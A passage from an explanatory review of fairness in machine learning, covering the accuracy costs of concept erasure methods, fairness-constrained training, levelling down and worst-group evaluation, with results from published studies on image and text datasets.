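where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With β = 0.5 and a = 0.90, the result is 0.74. For the reverse comparison, 1 + β replaces 1 − β and the AUROC rises to 0.97. But with equal numbers of men and women, comparisons of the first kind make up 56% of the total and the reverse only 6%, so a model that scored 0.90 on every kind of comparison would fall to about 0.81 overall. The formula assumes bell-shaped scores with equal spread. Across 85 pairs of attributes in the CelebA portraits, it predicted this part of the loss to within about 0.003 on average.

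They also tested LEACE on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the information to hide was the presence of a chest drain, which reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung was visible in 88% of the images with a drain and 11% of those without. They compared LEACE with their own variant, which equalises the averages only among patients with the same diagnosis.

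| Task | No erasure | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Collapsed lung, linear, images without drains only | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Drain, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

*AUROC on new patients, using a network trained on chest X-rays. The last row is for the strongest of the classifiers tested.*

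Drains are a known shortcut for this diagnosis, so the linear classifier might have lost some accuracy it should never have had. The third row suggests this is not the full explanation, because the AUROC still fell by 0.078 in comparisons where no patient has a drain. Most of the information about the lung also remained, since the neural network lost only 0.021. LEACE had mainly made that information unusable by linear classifiers, and it had not hidden the drain well either.

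Erasing within each diagnosis cut the linear loss by about three quarters and hid the drain about equally well from someone who knows the diagnosis. By design, this method keeps whatever information the diagnosis gives about the drain, so it would not suit a developer who wants demographic parity. An older method, which subtracts the overall difference between the groups from each patient's representation, made the drain easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis than it was without erasure.

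Linear erasure lowers AUROC only slightly when the attribute and the label are weakly related. Across the CelebA attribute-label pairs, the part of the loss that comes from comparing people in different groups averaged 0.011 to 0.014 for linear classifiers, depending on the network, and less than 0.002 for small neural networks. For linear classifiers, it was 0.031 to 0.039 in the third of pairs where the attribute and the label were most strongly related.

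### What erasure costs in text

Much of the evidence on text comes from a collection of short biographies in which the task is to predict a person's profession and the sensitive attribute is gender. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier to the edited representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158, so much of the earlier reduction had depended on leaving the classifier unchanged.

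Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, extended INLP to information that a linear classifier cannot read. Each round trains a small neural network f to predict the attribute, then moves every representation towards the boundary where that network is undecided:

x′ = x − f(x)∇f / ‖∇f‖²

Here ∇f is the direction in which the network's output changes fastest. With a linear classifier, the formula reduces to INLP's projection. They tested the method on the biographies and on tweets. For the tweets, the task was to tell positive from negative sentiment, and the attribute was whether the author wrote in African American English, a stand-in for race.

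| Method | Profession accuracy | Gap between genders | Gender recovered | Sentiment accuracy | Gap between dialects | Dialect recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 15.6 | 99.3% | 73.9% | 30.2 | 75.7% |
| INLP | 75.7% | 13.5 | 95.8% | 69.6% | 17.6 | 62.3% |
| Gradient-based projection | 78.8% | 9.9 | 69.7% | 72.9% | 9.2 | 56.5% |

*Gaps are in percentage points of true positive rate. "Recovered" is the accuracy of a new neural network trained to predict the attribute. The profession results use BERT without further training.*

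The gradient-based method removed more information than INLP and lost less accuracy, so INLP lost more accuracy than hiding the attribute required. Iskander and colleagues point to a result by Kumar and colleagues showing that each INLP projection shrinks the representation.

As the number of rounds increased, the gap between dialects in the tweets fell quickly at first and then levelled off, while sentiment accuracy declined gradually throughout. The trend was the same for the biographies. Most of the benefit therefore came early, and later rounds mainly reduced accuracy.

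The losses in the table are small partly because the method stopped once accuracy on a validation set fell below 98% of its original value, or sooner if a new classifier could barely detect the attribute. The five models tested lost between 1.4% and 2.0% of their original accuracy, close to the 2% limit. However, in a separate test that ran for 50 rounds with larger and smaller networks, the largest drop on the biographies was only 1.2%.

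A small loss of accuracy can also mean that little was erased. After Iskander and colleagues trained BERT on the profession task, INLP lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 85.1%, but a new classifier could still identify gender 97.1% of the time. Their own method reduced that figure to 65.5% but lowered accuracy by 1.5 points.

Erasing information from word vectors seems to do only slight damage to their general usefulness. Iskander and colleagues compared the similarity of word pairs' vectors with people's ratings of how similar the words are. The correlation was 0.400 before erasing gender and 0.387 to 0.393 afterwards, depending on the method.

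Belrose and colleagues ran a more demanding test on large language models, but they erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, instead of a sensitive attribute. They applied LEACE at every layer and measured how many bits the model needed to encode each byte of text, where fewer is better. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the figure rose from 0.69 to 1.73. Erasing the same number of randomly chosen directions left it at 0.69. Grammar is central to predicting text, so this is close to the parallel case in the angle example, and erasing gender or race could hurt performance much less.

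In the same experiment, an older linear method raised the figure to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 of a model that predicts from word frequencies alone. Someone using only that method would have greatly overestimated how much the original model depends on parts of speech.

### The best trade-off within reach

These comparisons show which methods lose less accuracy, but not how much loss is unavoidable. Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024), in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, tried to estimate that minimum. They define two curves, each giving the highest possible accuracy at every level of unfairness:

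- The label-space curve is for an ideal predictor that knows everyone's label and sensitive attribute. No method can do better.
- The data-space curve is for the best predictor that can learn from the available inputs, such as photographs.

A model below the data-space curve could improve through better training, but it can reach the space between the curves only with better or more data.

To estimate the data-space curve, they trained a network to minimise

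(1 − λ) × task loss + λ × dependence on the attribute

and repeated this for many values of λ between 0 and 1. The dependence term captures nonlinear relations as well as linear ones. For demographic parity it covers everyone at once, and for equalized odds it covers people with the same label. An exact formula sets the last layer, which makes the results more stable than those of adversarial training.

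They estimated the curves for recognising high cheekbones in CelebA, with sex and age combined as the sensitive attribute, and for predicting employment in American census data, with age as the sensitive attribute. Under equalized odds, the label-space curve was almost flat at 100%, because a perfect predictor satisfies that condition. The data-space curve was about 20 percentage points lower when the fairness requirement was loose and about 40 points lower when it was strict. For these tasks, moving from the loose requirement to the strict one lowered accuracy by roughly 20 points, even with the best method they could find.

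On FairFace, a collection of portraits, they found no trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The task was to recognise sex without depending on race. The estimated best predictor was 96.2% accurate, with almost equal true positive rates across seven racial groups. Adversarial training reached 93.4% and was less fair. If the estimate is right, the 2.8-point gap came from the training method rather than from removing useful information.

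The estimated curves could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Dehdashtian and colleagues fitted them to all the available data without holding any back for testing, so the curves may be better than what a model could achieve on new people. But their training procedure isn't guaranteed to find the best solution, and they think the curves are probably suboptimal. On FairFace, a few large pretrained models did better than the data-space curve, which the researchers attribute to the extra images those models had learned from.

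## Where accuracy goes in fairness-constrained training, and who bears the loss

A developer can also leave the representation alone and put a condition on the predictions. One way is to add a penalty to the training objective:

minimise error + λ × gap between groups

The gap can be a difference in positive prediction rates, for demographic parity, or in error rates, for equalized odds. A larger λ usually gives a smaller gap and more errors. The other way is to set a limit ε on the gap in advance:

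minimise error, subject to gap ≤ ε

### Training with charges and discounts

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, solve the second problem with a method that works for almost any kind of classifier. For demographic parity, it has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on examples in which every error costs 1.
2. Compare each group's rate of positive predictions with the overall rate.
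3. If a group's rate is too high, add a charge to every positive prediction for that group. If it is too low, give a discount.
4. Train a new classifier to minimise the total cost, including the charges and discounts, and return to step 2.
5. Stop when neither a different classifier nor different charges would improve much on the average of the rounds so far. For each new person, the final model picks one of the trained classifiers at random.

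Suppose accepting a man adds 0.2 to the loss and accepting a woman subtracts 0.2. If a man has a probability p of a positive outcome, the expected loss is (1 − p) + 0.2 for accepting him and p for rejecting him. Accepting him gives the lower expected loss only if p is above 0.6. For a woman, the cut-off is 0.4. These adjustments therefore work like separate cut-offs, provided the classifier can tell men from women.

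The random choice in the last step lets the model meet limits that no single classifier meets. If one classifier accepts 38% of women and another accepts 42%, using each half the time gives 40%. But two identical applicants can then get different answers. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a simpler version that tries a range of penalties and returns one classifier. The limit the developer sets applies to each group's distance from the overall rate, so the gap between two groups can be up to twice that limit, according to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on bias mitigation methods.

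Agarwal and colleagues proved that their method comes close to the most accurate fair model possible with the chosen type of classifier, and gets closer with more data. In tests on data about income, reoffending, law students and occupations, it could usually remove most of the gap between groups with little loss of accuracy. The main exception was the Dutch census data on occupations, where men and women have very different base rates.

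### The price of reversing a decision

To reduce a gap in positive predictions, a model has to change its decisions about some people. If a person has a probability p of a positive outcome, the best decision is wrong with a probability of p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. Reversing it makes the larger one the probability of error, which adds

|2p − 1|

expected errors. This is 0.1 for someone with a probability of 45% and 0.6 for someone with a probability of 20%.

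Suppose a college wants to accept applicants who will pass its course, and it knows each applicant's chance of passing.

| Chance of passing | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 20 |
| 65% | 10 | 0 |
| 55% | 10 | 0 |
| 45% | 0 | 10 |
| 35% | 0 | 10 |
| 10% | 40 | 60 |

The most accurate policy accepts everyone with a chance above 50%, which means 60 men and 20 women. To narrow the gap with the least loss of accuracy, the college first reverses its decisions about the men at 55% and the women at 45%, then moves on to those at 65% and 35%.

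| Gap in acceptance rates | Men accepted | Women accepted | Expected errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 60 | 20 | 32 | 84% |
| 20 points | 50 | 30 | 34 | 83% |
| None | 40 | 40 | 40 | 80% |

Closing the first half of the gap lowers accuracy by one percentage point, and closing the second half lowers it by another three. This loss does not follow from the base-rate theorem, which requires the two groups' error rates to add up to at least 20 points. They already add up to 32 before the college changes any decisions.

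Menon and Williamson (2017) proved the general result in *The cost of fairness in classification*. They measure the loss from reversing a decision as |p − c|, where c is the best cut-off without a fairness constraint. When c is 50%, this is half the number of extra errors. They also proved that the curve of lost accuracy against fairness is convex, so each further reduction in the gap loses at least as much accuracy as the previous reduction of the same size. This may not hold if the developer measures fairness by the ratio of the two rates instead of the difference.

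The shape of the curve depends on the data. A constraint does not reduce accuracy if the most accurate model already satisfies it. If the inputs determine every outcome, as in the earlier example of a bank that knows who will repay, each reversed decision adds one full error and the loss rises in a straight line. Small corrections reduce accuracy only slightly when there are people near the cut-off, and only then, which is also how Rodolfa and colleagues explained the negligible losses in the public programmes they studied.

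The size of each group affects whose decisions change. With 900 men and 100 women, accepting one more woman raises the women's acceptance rate by one percentage point, while rejecting one more man lowers the men's rate by only 0.11 points. Among people equally close to the cut-off, changing a decision about a woman therefore closes nine times as much of the gap as changing one about a man, for the same number of errors. The correction that adds the fewest errors mostly changes decisions about the smaller group, which gains places but also receives more of the mistaken acceptances.

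### When the model does not receive the attribute

The college could set separate cut-offs because it knew who was a man and who was a woman. Many developers use the sensitive attribute only in training and withhold it when the model makes predictions. Menon and Williamson derived the best rule for this case. If q is the probability that an applicant is a man, judging from the other inputs, the model should accept the applicant when

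p > c + λ(q − c̄)

where c̄ is a constant. The cut-off rises with the applicant's resemblance to the men in the data. If c and c̄ are both 0.5 and λ is 0.3, the cut-off is 0.62 for an applicant with q = 0.9 and 0.38 for one with q = 0.1. A woman whose file resembles a typical man's then loses her place if her chance of passing is 60%, and a man whose file resembles a typical woman's gets in with a chance of 40%.

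Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) demonstrated this with invented hiring data in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* Past hiring decisions in the data depended only on work experience. On average, men had more experience and women had longer hair. They applied a well-known method that pushes a classifier towards equal hiring rates without giving it the applicant's sex. The classifier used hair length, so it rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the old rule would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men whom the old rule would have rejected.

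The researchers repeated the test with about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at almost the same rate, so the researchers added bias by changing a quarter of the women's positive labels to negative. Although the other inputs revealed little about gender (AUROC 0.59), five of the 43 applicants who lost a place because of the fairness constraint were women. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that the constraint favoured applicants to sub-fields that more women had historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants to male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. The constraint could therefore hurt women who wanted to study machine learning.

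Withholding the attribute also makes the correction less efficient. Lipton and colleagues proved that, for given acceptance rates in each group, no model without the attribute can be more accurate than one that applies a separate cut-off for each group to the best available risk estimates. In the admissions data, the women's predicted acceptance rate was 71.4% of the men's without a constraint and at most 77.6% with the constrained method. Separate cut-offs raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to about 100% with a further accuracy loss of less than one percentage point. On a dataset of credit card defaults, the constrained method lowered accuracy from 82% to 74% and made the two groups' rates slightly less equal. Lipton and colleagues attribute results like this to that method's approximations, so the credit result is weaker evidence about constraints in general than the theorem is.

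### Networks that infer the group

A photograph usually reveals a person's sex much more clearly than an application form does, so an image network under a fairness constraint can come close to using separate cut-offs for each sex. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues tested whether networks do this in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022). They trained networks on the CelebA portraits to predict one attribute, such as whether the person was smiling, with demographic parity for another, such as sex. For each of 72 attribute pairs, they used 12 strengths of a penalty on the gap between the groups' average scores. They then trained a linear probe to recover the sensitive attribute from the last layer.

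In 71 of the 72 cases, the probe tended to become more accurate as the penalty increased, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the task was to predict whether annotators had called someone attractive, the probe's accuracy at predicting sex rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%. The constraint therefore tended to make sensitive information easier to recover from the representation, whereas erasure is meant to remove it.

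To find out whether the networks used this information, Lohaus and colleagues built an explicit model of how a network might use it. They trained a network with two outputs, f for the task and g for the sensitive attribute, and combined them as

f + a₁g + a₂

with constants a₁ and a₂. This has the same form as Menon and Williamson's rule, with g standing in for the probability of being a man. On the attractiveness task, the combination reproduced a constrained network's decisions about as well as a second constrained network trained from a different random start.

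They then replaced each person's value of g with a typical value for the other sex. For the fairest networks, this changed up to 30% of the decisions, compared with about 7% from simply retraining a network. With a method that instead relabels training examples near the cut-off to equalize the groups, the share was up to 35%. The share was small on the smiling task, where the constraint had narrowed the gap only from 15 to 10 points. The test was on the two-part model, not the constrained network, but their decisions matched closely, so the network was probably also treating men and women differently.

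A loss of accuracy under a fairness constraint is therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped using a sensitive attribute. The model may lose accuracy because it now uses the attribute to offset a group difference that had helped it predict the label. Lohaus and colleagues limit their conclusion to some methods and datasets, and they do not expect it to hold for fair representation learning.

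Since 1991, American law has prohibited using different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests, even to help a disadvantaged group. Lohaus and colleagues argue that a network that infers sex and adjusts its decisions based on it does the same thing, and is likely to be unlawful in many settings. They want the law to change so that developers can use such methods to reduce unequal outcomes.

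### Levelling down

A model's results can also be made equal across groups by worsening them for the better-served group. This is called levelling down when no other group benefits. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain it with a cancer screening system. Suppose the system finds 60% of future cancers in Black patients and 80% in white patients. The developer can lower the cut-off for Black patients until the system finds 70% of their cancers, though this causes more false alarms. If lowering it further would cause too many, the developer can close the remaining gap by raising the cut-off for white patients until the system finds only 70% of theirs. This second change makes the system miss ten more of every 100 white patients who will develop cancer, without helping any Black patients.

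Standard fairness methods tend to take this second step because they look for the most accurate model that satisfies the constraint. Equal rates can be high or low, and changing the least certain decisions in both groups equalizes them with the smallest loss of accuracy. In the college example, the most accurate way to reach parity rejects 20 more men, 12 of whom would have passed. To reach parity without rejecting any more men, the college would have to accept 60 women, including 20 with only a 10% chance of passing. Accuracy would fall to 74% instead of 80%.

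Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, has an introductory example that applies the method of Agarwal and colleagues to the Adult income data. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran this example, enforcing equal positive prediction rates, then equal true positive rates, then equal true negative rates. Each time, the rate rose for the group that had been worse off and fell for the other. They found the same pattern in a second toolkit with credit data. Developers can easily overlook the fall because fairness reports often give only the gap between the groups, not each group's rate.

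They object to levelling down because it harms people unnecessarily where performance is valuable in itself, as in medicine. It also shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected, can stigmatise the groups it is meant to help, and does nothing about the causes of the original inequality. Equality law aims to improve the position of disadvantaged people, and a smaller gap alone does not do that. They argue that most theories of distributive justice also consider how well off people are, so developers should justify using a method that counts only the gap, which they rarely do.

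The objection is strongest when one group's loss brings no benefit to another. If the college has exactly 80 places, it can accept 20 more women only by accepting 20 fewer men, so the men's loss is part of the remedy. Mittelstadt and colleagues criticize cases without this tradeoff, such as a screening system that misses cancers in white patients even though there are enough scanners for everyone.

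### When every group does worse

In image recognition, fairness methods can harm even the group they are supposed to help. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) compared existing methods, including oversampling, penalties and adversarial training, on CelebA. The methods reduced the gap in error rates between men and women, but they lowered accuracy for both sexes, and more for the better-served one. All but one of the methods also lowered the true positive rate.

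Zietlow and colleagues trace the problem to memorisation. Large image networks can reach almost zero error on their training pictures for every group, so a penalty on the gap between the groups' error rates has little effect, as with group DRO at first on CelebA. The gap appears only on new pictures, where it depends on how well the network generalises for each group. A network that guesses at random has equal error rates, so anything that damages a network enough can make it look fairer. This explanation does not apply to demographic parity, because a network that has memorised the labels still violates parity if the groups' base rates differ.

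In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared 13 methods on three image collections, repeating each experiment ten times. Among the six methods that change the training process, adversarial removal had the lowest accuracy on every collection and also left the largest gap between groups.

| Task | Sensitive attribute | Adversarial removal | Separate outputs for each group | Discarding images to balance groups | Bias Mimicking |
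|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair (CelebA) | Sex | 0.495 | 0.207 | 0.048 | 0.247 |
| Sex (UTKFace portraits) | Age | 0.863 | 0.810 | 0.256 | 0.315 |
| Sex (UTKFace portraits) | Race | 0.234 | 0.016 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10S) | Colour or grey image | 0.282 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.012 |

*The larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates; 0 means equalized odds.*

Yang, Jiang and colleagues found that Bias Mimicking, which resamples the data so that the sensitive attribute is unrelated to the label, gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness, though no method was best on every dataset. They suggest that adversarial removal fails because other features can still stand in for the attribute, and that it loses accuracy because it damages features connected with the attribute, but they did not test either explanation. The ranking may not hold for other kinds of image, since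 adversarial removal gave the smallest average fairness gap when Yang, Zhang and colleagues moved chest X-ray models to new hospitals.

### When lost accuracy is a fair price

Accuracy counts every error equally, but some errors often do more harm than others. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that a model that classifies everyone as healthy is over 99% accurate for a cancer that affects fewer than 1% of people. Suppose a missed cancer is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm. Flagging a patient then reduces expected harm whenever their risk is above 5%. For a patient with a 20% risk, flagging instead of clearing raises the expected number of errors from 0.2 to 0.8, but it lowers the expected harm from 3.8 to 0.8, measured in false alarms. A fairness constraint that makes a model flag more patients like this one lowers its accuracy but improves its decisions.

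This defence covers the first step in the screening example, where the system finds more cancers in Black patients, but not the second, where it finds fewer in white patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore propose replacing equal rates with minimum ones. If the minimum is 70%, the system must find at least 70% of cancers in every group, but the developer doesn't have to lower the rate for a group already at 80%. Lipton and colleagues describe a similar safeguard for separate cut-offs, which guarantees that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a positive decision they would have had without the constraint.

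Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its accuracy on the group it serves worst and collecting more data for that group. When that is impossible, they generate new training images by blending similar portraits that share a label. An adaptive version of this method repeatedly uses images held back from training to check which group the model performs worst on, then adds new images for that group.

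| Groups and training set | Method | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women, 10,000 images | Standard | 89.4% | 85.7% | 23.2 points |
| Men and women, 10,000 images | Adaptive | 89.6% | 85.9% | 25.0 points |
| Sex and label combined, 160,000 images | Standard | 87.4% | 61.7% | 22.0 points |
| Sex and label combined, 160,000 images | Adaptive | 85.8% | 68.1% | 12.3 points |

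*Averages over 32 CelebA labels.*

With four groups defined by sex and label, accuracy rose by 6.3 points for the worst-served group and fell by 1.6 points overall. With two groups defined by sex alone, accuracy rose slightly both overall and for the worse-served sex, but the gap in true positive rates widened by almost two points. A developer who looked only at that gap would have chosen the less accurate network.
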